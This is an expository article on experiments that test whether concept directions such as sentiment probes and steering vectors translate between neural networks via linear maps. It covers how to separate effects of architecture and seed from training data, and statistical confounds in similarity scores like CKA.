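# Separating a change of substrate from a change of training data in tests of whether concepts translate between neural networks

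## What translatability experiments test, and what counts as substrate and as data

A neural network is a stack of layers that do simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network does its task well. When the network processes a sentence or an image, each layer outputs a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. Many concepts that people recognise, such as whether a text is praise or a complaint, correspond to directions in the space of these activations. Translatability experiments take such a direction from one network, convert it with a linear map, and test whether it represents the same concept in a second network.

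The results of translatability experiments bear on whether concepts depend on the substrate that learns them. But networks that differ in substrate have usually also learned from different text, so a successful or failed translation has more than one possible explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem in what sense large models trained differently learn similar representations. It groups differences in random seed, width, architecture, data and objective under that problem, but they need to be treated separately.

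### One concept as a direction

Sentiment is a convenient example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave short, templated film reviews to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models with public weights. In each review the adjective and the verb were both positive (incredible, enjoyed) or both negative (horrible, hated). The simplest way to find a concept direction is to subtract the average activations over the negative reviews from the average over the positive ones. Another is to train a logistic regression classifier to tell the two groups apart and use its weights as the direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the two methods gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 99%, where 100% means identical.

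Such a direction can serve as a probe, w, or as a steering direction, δ. The probe scores how positive the text is by multiplying each number in the activation h by the matching number in w and adding up the products, which gives w·h. Steering adds a multiple of δ to h while the model runs, which changes the output. Tigges and colleagues started a model on an enthusiastic film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed more or less coherent. When they instead removed the direction from the activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real one-sentence reviews.

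The same vector may not work equally well for probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The directions ranged from the plain mean difference to a version corrected for how much activations vary within each class. For both sentiment and truthfulness, the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the three models. In Gemma, the mean difference for sentiment ranks a positive review above a negative one only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing, yet adding it to the activations still changes what the model predicts. A claim that a concept translates is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the concept translates for probing, steering or both.

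### The experiment, step by step

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred their directions between the three models, and their procedure is a good template. Below, A is the source model and B is the target.

1. Find the concept in A. They took 2,000 customer reviews from Yelp, half of them positive, recorded A's activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) in a layer a little under halfway through the model, and computed the direction from part of the set.
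2. Run A and B on the same inputs. These fitting inputs were 12,800 passages of neutral text from Wikipedia, with no sentiment labels.
3. Fit a linear map, a matrix M and an offset b, so that h_B ≈ M h_A + b. The fit minimises the squared error and adds a penalty on large entries, which keeps the matrix from chasing noise.
4. Carry the direction across and test it in B on reviews that played no part in finding it. For a probe, the test is how often a positive review outscores a negative one. For a steering direction, it is how far the odds shift towards positive words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was", at a strength that disturbs B's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount.

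In practice, translatability means a ratio that compares the imported direction with B's own direction for the same concept. Suppose B's own probe ranks 95% of pairs correctly and the imported probe ranks 90% correctly. Guessing gets 50%, so the imported probe keeps (90 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 89%, of the above-chance performance of B's own probe.

Because the map in step 2 is fitted on neutral text, it can't have learned from labelled reviews how B represents sentiment. The imported direction therefore works only to the extent that both models encode sentiment along directions the map has already matched using that text.

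The inputs used to fit a map between two models are also easy to confuse with the models' training data. In an early experiment of this type, *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) fitted linear maps from many image-recognition models to CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with text. CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "in a tree" then picked out suitable pictures from another model's converted activations. Every map was fitted on images from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. The other models had also trained on ImageNet, but CLIP had trained on other data, with a different objective and text as its supervision. Showing both models the same pictures while fitting the map did not remove those differences.

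### Why probes and steering directions travel by different routes

Step 4 has a complication. If the map is exact, moving A's activation from h_A to h_A + δ moves B's from M h_A + b to M h_A + Mδ + b. The offset b cancels in the difference, so a steering direction δ in A corresponds to Mδ in B.

A probe is a recipe for a score, and the recipe has to give the same score when it starts from B's activation. This calls for a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ R h_B + c, which researchers fit separately with the two models exchanged. (R is generally not the inverse of M, which does not even exist when the two activations have different lengths.) Substituting into w·h_A gives

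w·h_A ≈ w·(R h_B) + w·c = (Rᵀw)·h_B + w·c,

where Rᵀ is the transpose of R, its rows and columns swapped. The last term shifts every score equally and leaves the ranking alone. The probe in B is Rᵀw.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let A's activation have coordinates a₁ for sentiment and a₂ for formality, and let B hold the same information as b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₂. Then M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and R has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The direction (1, 0) is both the probe and the steering direction for sentiment in A.

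- Steering: raising a₁ by 1 and leaving a₂ alone raises b₁ by 1 and leaves b₂ alone. The steering direction in B is again (1, 0), which is Mδ.
- Probing: sentiment in B equals b₁ − b₂, so the probe is (1, −1), which is Rᵀw.

A formal, unfavourable review with a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 3 sits at (2, 3) in B. The correct probe gives 2 − 3 = −1, the same score as in A. The direction (1, 0), misused as a probe, gives +2, a favourable score, because it adds formality to sentiment. The opposite mistake is to steer B along the probe (1, −1), which raises sentiment by 2 but also lowers formality by 1.

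The example works because M shears the space. A Procrustes map allows only rotation and reflection. An unrestricted linear map also allows shearing and uneven stretching, as Wu and Khosla (2026) point out in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. If M is a rotation, R is its transpose, so Rᵀ = M and the same rule applies to both roles.

With real models, the choice of rule can decide the result. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes carried into Gemma by the correct rule kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. The same probes carried forward through M kept between −10 and 17%, where a negative figure means worse than guessing. For steering, the wrong rule did its damage in the other direction, from Gemma to the other two models. Gemma's mean differences steered those models at 62 to 81% of the strength of the models'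 own mean differences when carried through M, but at −13 to 7% when carried by the probe rule. An experimenter who used one rule for everything could have concluded that Gemma's concepts did not translate to the other models.

The two rules extend to larger objects. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved whole sparse autoencoders between models of the same family. A sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation into many features, few of which are active at once. Its encoder, which detects features, goes through the reverse map, and its decoder, which writes them back, goes through the forward map. Chen and colleagues trained the two maps together, with a penalty that pushes each to undo the other. Their transfers also had a limit that better fitting cannot remove. If A's activation has fewer dimensions than B's, everything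 transferred lies in a subspace of B's space with no more dimensions than A has, so the transfer cannot capture anything B represents outside that subspace.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

These transfers are of practical interest because a tool built for one model might then work on the next. They are of more interest because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners come to use the same high-level concepts when they learn about the same world. The argument for it starts from physics. To predict what a gearbox will do, one needs the angle of each gear and almost nothing about the positions of its atoms. A few totals, such as energy and volume, are enough to predict how a box of gas affects distant things. If a few summaries carry nearly all the information that matters at a distance, learners built in very different ways all benefit from finding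 them.

The hypothesis has three parts: that the world allows such summaries, that they are the concepts people use, and that different learners converge on them. Translation between networks provides evidence about the third. If learners do converge, people can hope to find counterparts of their own concepts inside machines built very differently from a brain, and to specify what they want using concepts the machine already has. If concepts instead change with the substrate, people will have to work out how to translate between their concepts and the machine's for each new architecture.

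According to the related Platonic representation hypothesis, the internal representations of AI models converge as the models grow. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models and found a good deal of agreement about the broad arrangement of sentences, but much less about which sentences lie closest together. So even if representations converge in general, a given concept may not carry over from one model to another.

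A toy case shows what a change of substrate alone would look like. *Translating between Latent Spaces*, written during a 2022 research sprint under John Wentworth, describes a strip of ten cells in which a red circle moves steadily right and a pair of blue circles bounces back and forth. One model tracks the objects, with coordinates for red's position, blue's position and blue's direction. The other tracks the state of each cell. Both models contain the concept of blue's velocity, but it is a single coordinate in the first and has to be worked out from the cells in the second. The write-up proposes learning the translation with a decision tree or a neural network, and the set-up does not guarantee that a linear map would work. A failed linear translation is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

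In that toy case both models describe exactly the same world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, impose the same condition by assuming that two agents already make the same predictions about the relevant observations. Under that assumption, they prove when one agent can be sure that its concepts are a function of the other's, whatever concepts the other uses. Two language models trained on different text may not make the same predictions, and then the guarantee does not apply.

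Data may shape concepts at least as much as substrate does. Human brains are nearly alike everywhere, yet some ancient cultures had no number zero. A model trained to predict English captions has to pick up English categories, whatever its architecture. If two such models agree, the cause may be the structure of the world or only the habits of English speakers.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found a case where the data alone account for an agreement between models. Language models represent each number from 0 to 999 as a vector, and across the series these vectors show a repeating pattern with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The pattern appears in transformers (the dominant architecture today), several rival designs and older word vectors. It also appears in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved. Someone who compared only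 the models could easily have concluded that very different learners develop the pattern independently.

### Substrate, data and the four things experimenters vary

Substrate here means what carries out the computation: a model's initial weights, architecture and size. Training data means the text or images the model learned from, including their distribution, the particular documents and their amount. Experiments vary four factors, three in the substrate and one in the data.

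The random seed determines the random choices in training, above all the initial weights. Changing it is the smallest possible change of substrate, and the seed baseline is how much two models differ when only their seeds differ. Architecture is the plan of the computation. For example, a transformer has direct access to earlier words, while a recurrent network carries a running summary from one word to the next. Size is the number of layers and the length of the activations. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pythia suite, whose models range from 14 million to 12 billion weights and were all trained on the same data, which makes them useful for comparing sizes. Outside such suites, larger models have often been trained on more text, so comparing sizes also means comparing data. The fourth factor is the training data.

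### Cases that fit neither side

**Tokenizer.** A tokenizer cuts text into the units a language model processes. One tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole where another splits it into "dog" and "s". Changing the tokenizer leaves the documents the same, so it isn't quite a change of data, but the model receives the documents only as these units. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models that shared an architecture, a corpus and, as far as possible, initial weights, each with a different tokenizer. They gave every model 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-by-byte tokenizer and 471 for Gemma 2's. Giving every model the same amount of text would have made the number of training steps unequal, which they judged worse because the length of training strongly affects performance.

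The units a tokenizer produces can also change the task. Fu and colleagues trained models to add numbers. When the tokenizer split large numbers into several tokens, the models had to compute a sum and discard the carry for each piece of the answer, and they developed circular representations of number. When each number was a single token, the representations varied with the optimiser. A tokenizer is closer to data than to substrate, and experiments that change either the data or the substrate should keep the tokenizer fixed.

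A new seed usually changes the order of the training text as well as the initial weights. In the Pythia code, it also changes the training sequences themselves. The program shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed puts different documents side by side and makes the cuts in different places. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore write of "batch composition" instead of data order. It seems reasonable to count these changes as part of the seed, although runs with different seeds then share their documents but not their exact training sequences. A stricter experiment would keep the sequences fixed and change only the initial weights.

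**Training objective.** Two models can train on the same documents with different objectives, such as predicting the next word, filling in a missing word, or matching a picture to its caption. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports a regression of the similarity between models on ten of their properties, over all 435 pairs from a set of 30. Text objectives in both models were associated with much higher similarity, and differing text-and-image objectives with lower similarity. These are correlations among models that also differ in many other ways, so they are better evidence that experiments should control for the objective than of how large its effect is. Changing the objective often changes the data as well, since a model can learn to match pictures to captions only if the pictures have captions.

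**Optimiser.** The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights. It adds no information about the world, so it is closer to substrate than to data, but the network doesn't use it once training ends. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimiser, like the choice of architecture, affects the kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. For example, Fu and colleagues found that their transformers and modern recurrent networks learned the same periodic pattern in the number vectors with every optimiser they used, but how well a linear probe could read a number's remainder from those vectors depended on the optimiser. Translatability experiments transfer probes between networks, so the effect of a change of optimiser could be mistaken for the effect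 of a change of architecture.

**Number of tokens.** Training on additional documents adds data and also lengthens training, while a second pass over the same documents only lengthens training. If an experiment reports only the total number of tokens, readers can't tell whether a larger total came from new documents or repeated ones.

### Three meanings of "different data"

"Different data" can mean new documents from the same source. For example, researchers could train two models on random halves of a large web collection, which would share subjects, style and word frequencies but contain different pages. If a concept direction failed to translate between these models, beyond what a change of seed would explain, it would depend on particular documents. Few people expect that of a concept as common as sentiment, though they might expect it of rare facts and names.

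A change of data can mean a different source. The Pile, on which the Pythia models trained, is a curated collection of English documents, while FineWeb-Edu, which Fu and colleagues used, consists of web pages selected for educational value. Moving from one to the other changes the documents, their topics and which words occur together. The size of the change is hard to state, since many collections draw on the same crawls of the web and two with different names may share pages. Fu and colleagues made a more controlled change of distribution. They kept the web text but replaced each number with a random draw, so that every number stayed as common as before but lost its connection with the surrounding words. The periodic pattern survived, while a linear probe for the remainder fell to chance. A concept can evidently depend on some statistical features of a text and not on others.

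A change of training data can also mean a change in its amount. In the regression over 435 pairs of models, similarity rose with the number of text tokens used to train whichever model in the pair had been trained on less text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* interprets this as noise, meaning that a model trained on less text has a noisier version of the same structure. If that is right, a difference in amount lowers translatability even when the models' concepts don't differ, and more training would fix it. More of the same text would not obviously fix a difference in source.

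### What a clean test has to measure

A clean test of substrate measures how far translatability falls below the seed baseline when the substrate changes and the data do not. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe keeps 95% of its performance between two transformers that differ only in seed, and 90% between a transformer and a recurrent network trained on the same text. The change of architecture then accounts for 5 points of the 10-point loss, because the other 5 are lost even when only the seed changes. This attribution holds only if the transformer and the recurrent network also had the same tokenizer, objective, optimiser and number of tokens, and if neither inherited weights from the other or learned from its output.

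Now suppose the architecture and size stay the same, the source of the training text changes, and the probe keeps 75%. The change of text would then account for a loss of 20 points, compared with 5 for the change of architecture, so the concept would depend more on the training text than on the architecture. Probes carried between Sadeghi and Becker's three models kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance, but the loss can't be divided this way because the models come from different companies and differ in initial weights, architecture, size, tokenizer and training text all at once.

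## How test inputs, maps and scores can create or hide a difference

Dividing a drop in translation score between substrate and training data makes sense only if the drop comes from the models. The score also depends on the test inputs, how flexible the map is and the formula used to calculate the score. Any of these can give unrelated networks a high score, and some can make networks that learned different things look the same.

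### How a map can fit noise

Suppose that each of model A's activations is a vector of 768 numbers, all random noise unrelated to the input. An experimenter records these activations on 1,000 inputs and uses ordinary least squares to fit a linear map, with an offset, from them to model B's activations on the same inputs. On those 1,000 inputs, the map explains about 77% of the variance in B's activations.

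Each coordinate of B's activation has 1,000 values, and once the offset accounts for their average, they can vary in 999 independent ways. Each of A's 768 coordinates lets the map match one more of these, whether or not it carries any information, so the expected share is 768/999. With 999 coordinates of noise, the fit would be perfect.

On new inputs, the map explains none of the variance. If the noise is Gaussian, the map's squared error is about 4.3 times that of always guessing B's average, because coefficients that fit the first 1,000 inputs by chance only add errors on new ones. Fitting the map on more inputs reduces this chance fit slowly. With 12,800 passages, the number Sadeghi and Becker used, noise vectors of 4,096 numbers would still explain 32% of the variance in the passages used for fitting if the fit had no penalty.

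A map's fit is therefore informative only on inputs that were not used to fit it. Splitting a collection in two doesn't guarantee this, because the same item may be in both halves. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, removed duplicates from collections of up to 15 million captioned pictures and still found near-copies, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

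Testing a transferred probe on new reviews gives some protection against a map that has fitted only noise. Such a map turns a sentiment probe into an arbitrary direction, which on average ranks new reviews no better than guessing. The experimenter loses this protection by fitting the map on the same reviews later used to test the probe.

### Scores that rise with width and depth

Many studies fit no map and compute a similarity score directly from the two sets of activations. The most common is CKA (centred kernel alignment), which measures whether pairs of inputs that are similar in A are also similar in B. Let X and Y hold the activations of A and B, one row per input, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

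CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 when the two arrangements match up to rotation and overall scale. A simpler score is neighbour overlap. For each input, it takes the k nearest other inputs in A and the k nearest in B, and counts what fraction they have in common.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that unrelated networks score above zero on both. If A and B are independent noise with unit variance, measured on n inputs, each entry of the covariance between them has an expected square of 1/(n−1) because the sample is finite. The numerator of CKA adds up d_A × d_B of these squares, where d is the length of the activations, so it stays above zero. After normalisation, chance alone produces a score of order d/n, which Gröger and colleagues call the width confounder.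 For two sets of noise with 768 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, CKA is about 0.43.

For neighbour overlap the chance level is k/(n−1), whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is 1%.

The inflation also occurs when two models really are similar. Gröger and colleagues worked out a case in which two models share part of their signal and the true CKA is below 1, say 0.25. If the number of inputs stays fixed and both models get wider, the measured CKA approaches 1. So a study that compares two small models and then two large ones on the same inputs can report growing similarity when only the width has changed.

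Width here means the number of directions along which the activations effectively vary, which can be far smaller than the number of values in each activation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact chance level of CKA as √(P_A P_B)/(n−1). P is the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the activations' principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 10 if the activations vary equally along ten directions, and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates.

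Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers rarely know which layer of A corresponds to which layer of B, so they often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the best. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the best of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues simulated layers of independent noise and found that the best CKA rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. The same problem arises when experimenters try a transferred probe at every layer and report the best result, unless they choose the layer using separate data.

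### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose one remedy for both problems. They keep A's activations in order and shuffle B's, so that A's activation for one sentence is paired with B's activation for another. Shuffling removes only the correspondence between the two sets, and each set keeps its width and overall statistics. The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the score on the correct pairing.
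2. Recompute it on at least 200 random shuffles.
3. Pool all these scores and take as the threshold τ the value that 95% of them do not exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the score on the correct pairing, or zero if s falls below τ.

A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes a calibrated score of 0.15/0.55, or 0.27. If two models are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several sentences from each article, the shuffle has to preserve the grouping.

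When a study reports the best score among many layer pairs, it has to repeat the whole search for each shuffle, applying the same shuffle to every layer. If it calibrates each pair separately and then takes the best, the reported score is still somewhat inflated.

Gröger and colleagues then re-examined the best-known evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, a comparison of 17 vision models with 12 language models (204 pairs) on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The original finding was that more capable language models are more similar to vision models. Calibration lowered the correlation between capability and similarity from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on the best rotation between the two models. The correlation barely changed for neighbour overlap, from 0.85 to 0.84.

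Calibration removed much of the evidence that CKA grows with capability, but all 204 pairs of models still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, which is evidence that the models are similar. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

### The dispute over which scores show convergence

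Three later papers have contested that conclusion or the evidence behind it. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the test set from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's and a language model's ten neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35 to 62% of neighbours on the larger sets, so the score alone does not explain the fall.

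In a small test set, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. With millions of items, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption naming the same make. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the test set as the set grew, the overlap stayed stable. They take this to mean that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

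*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and does not depend on exact distances, whereas CKA is global and does. The paper therefore introduces a score that is global but does not depend on exact distances. It links all the items in each model by a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects everything, and counts the links that the two trees share. After calibration, this score still rises with capability. Requiring the lengths of the shared links to agree as well weakened the rise, both for this score and for neighbour overlap. The paper argues that models converge on which items are related, both near and far, and much less on how far apart the items are.

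Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links the two trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour. Most of the tree score therefore measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1, which makes it weaker evidence of global agreement.

Shi and colleagues also found that calibration can remove a genuine trend. When the score is the best of many layer pairs, shuffling produces a threshold that follows the layers with the highest participation ratio. If that ratio rises faster than the real similarity, the trend can disappear. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. In the Pythia family it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its sign in all four families they tested.

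That result leaves global convergence an open question. Two of the four families have only three sizes each. Even at a fixed layer, a change in how the activations are preprocessed can reverse a trend, which makes the trend weak evidence about what models learn. In the BLOOMZ family, the CKA trend halfway through the model was 0.70 when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values and scaled each activation to unit length, but −1.00 when they only scaled. The trend in neighbour overlap also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92.

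The dispute also concerns vision and language models, which differ in architecture, data and objective at once. Its lessons for tests of substrate are mainly practical. To compare the score of a pair of models that differ in architecture with the score of a pair that differ only in random seed, both tests must use the same inputs, number of neighbours and preprocessing, with layers chosen in advance.

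### What untrained networks have in common

Shuffling gives the score of two unrelated networks, but networks can be related without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared every pair of 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for untrained versions of the same models with random weights.

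The width confounder probably accounts for some of the 0.864, since most of these models have activations thousands of numbers long and there were only 800 inputs. It can't account for all of it, because neighbour overlap with k = 5 was 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones, while chance would give 5/799, or less than 0.01.

Two problems that share most of their words, or have the same layout, tend to produce similar activations in any transformer, even an untrained one. Two transformers will therefore both represent these problems as close together. When Gröger and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA between the networks stayed at zero, but noise has no repeated words or layout to preserve.

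Architecture and structured inputs can produce a high score even without training. If two transformers trained on different text have a CKA of 0.8, that is not yet evidence that they learned the same concepts, or that changing the training data makes little difference, because they might have scored as high before training.

Usama and Chang go further and argue that training drives models apart, but their results support this less firmly. The trained models had a similarity score of 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. The average therefore depends heavily on which layers it includes, and in the earlier layers the trained models were about as similar to each other as untrained models were on average.

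A second comparison shows how much the choice of score matters. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B, which reads text from left to right, with the part of FLAN-T5 that reads it in both directions at once. These are the results for the middle layers.

| Score | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
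| Best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Training removed nearly all the similarity between the two models as measured by CKA, but increased it several-fold as measured by neighbour overlap. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this disagreement to a few coordinates with very large values in the trained models, which dominate CKA and the rotation score but affect the ranking of neighbours less.

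The formula from Shi and colleagues suggests that both CKA figures could be close to chance. There were at most 48 inputs, drawn from 24 pairs of related words or synonyms. If one very large coordinate dominates the trained activations, P is near 1 and the chance value is about 1/47, or 0.02. If the untrained activations spread evenly over 38 directions, the chance value is 38/47, or 0.81. Shuffling the inputs would show whether the figures are close to chance. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, so it is more a warning about CKA than a measurement of what training does.

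A test aimed at concepts gave a clearer result in the same study. In trained Qwen2, related words lay closer together than random pairs at all five layers that Cárdenas Piepereit examined. In the untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, none of 20 such tests was significant. The matching baseline for translatability replaces B with an untrained copy, refits the map and repeats the whole experiment. An imported probe may still beat guessing on the untrained copy, because an untrained network keeps traces of which words it received, and a word like "horrible" often signals a bad review. The part of the score that depends on learning is the trained model's improvement over this baseline.

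### Controls for the map

Shuffled pairs can test maps as well as scores. The experimenter pairs A's activation for each passage with B's activation for a different passage, refits the map, and uses it to transfer the concept direction. A probe transferred this way should rank reviews at chance. In steering, almost any strong push changes a model's output. A direction from the shuffled map, scaled to the same strength as the one being tested, shows how much of that change is unrelated to the concept. In a related control, Cárdenas Piepereit transferred activations from one model into another but inserted the activation for the wrong question.

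Another control is to use A's direction in B without a map, which is possible when the two models' activations have the same length. There is no reason to expect two networks that started from different random weights to use the same coordinates, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.016. If the unmapped direction works, the most likely explanation is that the models share inherited weights, for instance because both are later versions of one base model, and the pair is then weak evidence about independent learners. If it fails, the models could still be related in other ways, since two models can learn from the same teacher, or from text that one model generated, and still use different coordinates.

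Testing on held-out concepts guards against using a map that was fitted to the concept being tested. If an experimenter fits the map on film reviews, half positive and half negative, sentiment is one of the main differences between the inputs, and the least-squares fit will align it across the two models. A successful transfer then shows only that both models encode sentiment, which separate probes could have shown without a map. Sadeghi and Becker's neutral passages largely avoid this problem. A stricter design tests several concepts and removes every passage that bears on them from the fitting data. It also holds back some of the concepts until the layer and the size of the penalty are fixed, because those choices can be fitted to the test just as the map can.

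The last control restricts the map to a rotation. For two spaces of 768 dimensions, this halves the number of free parameters from 589,824 to about 294,528, but it matters more that a rotation can't stretch the space. If sentiment accounts for a large part of the variation in B and a tiny part in A, an unrestricted map can amplify it until the two match, but a rotation leaves it small. A concept that transfers by rotation therefore has a similar geometry in both models, while one that transfers only by an unrestricted map is linearly available in both but may account for a very different share of the variation or have different angles to other concepts.

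A rotation can still fit noise. Gröger and colleagues found that the rotation score's chance level grows with d/n, as CKA's does, so the rotation score also needs fresh inputs and shuffling.

### When both models know the test inputs

The controls so far mostly guard against scores that are too high because of chance, architecture or the map. The test inputs can also hide a difference in training data. For example, two models might have the same architecture and train on the same general web pages, but one also trains on chemistry papers and the other on court judgments. An experimenter fits a map on some encyclopaedia articles and tests it on others. In these articles, "solution" usually means the answer to a problem and "party" a political organisation or a celebration, and both models learned those uses from the shared web pages. The map works and the imported probes score well. The experimenter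 reports that the change of training data made no difference, although no test input involved anything that only one model had learned.

Averaging also hides a difference when only a few test inputs are unfamiliar. If translation is perfect on familiar text and fails completely on the rest, a test set with 95% familiar text gives a score of 95%.

Every such experiment shows both models the same inputs, but this does not control for what they were trained on. Sadeghi and Becker took their fitting inputs from Wikipedia, which is so common in training collections that all three of their models had probably learned from it. Their results show that sentiment transfers between models with this much in common, but not how well it would transfer between models trained on different text.

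Unfamiliar inputs can cause the opposite error. A map can be fitted along a direction only from inputs that vary along it. In the simplest case, with one coordinate in each model, a penalty of strength λ per input shrinks the fitted coefficient to v/(v + λ) of its correct value, where v is the variance of that coordinate over the fitting inputs. With λ = 0.1, a coordinate with variance 1 keeps 91% of its coefficient, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. If the encyclopaedia articles used for fitting hardly mention chemistry, a chemical concept may fail to transfer even between two models that both represent it well, and the failure will look like an effect of the training data.

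In a fairer design, researchers fit the map on broad text that includes some chemistry and law, then test it separately on general text, chemistry and law. They repeat this with two models that differ only in random seed. If the chemical concept transfers between those two models but not between the chemistry model and the law model, the difference in training data caused the failure. If it fails to transfer in both cases, the problem is in the map or the inputs.

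There is little direct evidence on familiarity, but the choice of inputs clearly changes scores. Koepke and colleagues changed how densely the inputs covered the world, without regard to what the models had seen in training, and an apparent agreement between vision and language models nearly vanished. Usama and Chang sorted their problems by difficulty and found that CKA between the same trained models was 0.897 on problems that most of them failed and 0.830 on problems that most of them solved. On mathematics alone, CKA was instead lower for hard problems (0.76) than for easy ones (0.89). The models were the same in every case, so different inputs alone could produce a gap of 0.07 or even 0.13 between two studies, without any difference in substrate or training data.

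## What theory predicts when two models learn from the same data

A successful translation is informative only if it could easily have failed. If mathematics guarantees a linear map between two models that learned from the same text, we learn little about the particular concept from success. Several theorems address whether such a map must exist. They differ mainly in whether they hold fixed the models' predictions, their training examples, or the part of the world that both models describe.

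### Equal predictions force a linear map

The clearest result concerns the last step of a model's computation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that turn an input x into an activation f(x) of m numbers and also store a vector g(y) of m numbers for each possible output y. In GPT-2, x is the text so far, f(x) is the activation just before the final linear layer, and y is the next token. The probability of an output is

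p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Many image classifiers have the same form.

Suppose that models A and B give every output the same probability on every input. A linear map between them follows in four steps.

1. Compare two outputs, y and y₀, in one model. The sum cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
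2. Since A and B make equal predictions, f_A(x)·(g_A(y) − g_A(y₀)) = f_B(x)·(g_B(y) − g_B(y₀)).
3. Write this equation for m different outputs y, and make the difference vectors the columns of two square matrices, L_A and L_B. The m equations become L_Aᵀ f_A(x) = L_Bᵀ f_B(x).
4. If L_B has an inverse, f_B(x) = M f_A(x), with M = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹ L_Aᵀ.

M does not depend on x, so the same matrix converts every activation. Step 4 requires the difference vectors to point in m independent directions, which takes at least m + 1 outputs. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition. Language models have more than enough outputs. For example, GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and the activations of its smallest version have 768 numbers.

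If L_A also has an inverse and A's activations span all m dimensions, every direction in A has an exact counterpart in B. A translated probe gives the same score as the original on every input, and a translated steering direction changes B's predictions exactly as the original changes A's. This is as true of a random direction that represents no concept as it is of a direction for sentiment.

The proof uses neither the architecture nor the training data, so A could be a transformer and B a recurrent network with twice as many layers. Training data matter only under a further assumption, that two models trained on the same text make the same predictions. They would if each had learned the distribution of the text perfectly from unlimited data. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why real models may not learn it perfectly. A fixed m limits the distributions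 a model can express. Also, because an exponential is never zero, the model gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, including many that never occur in real text.

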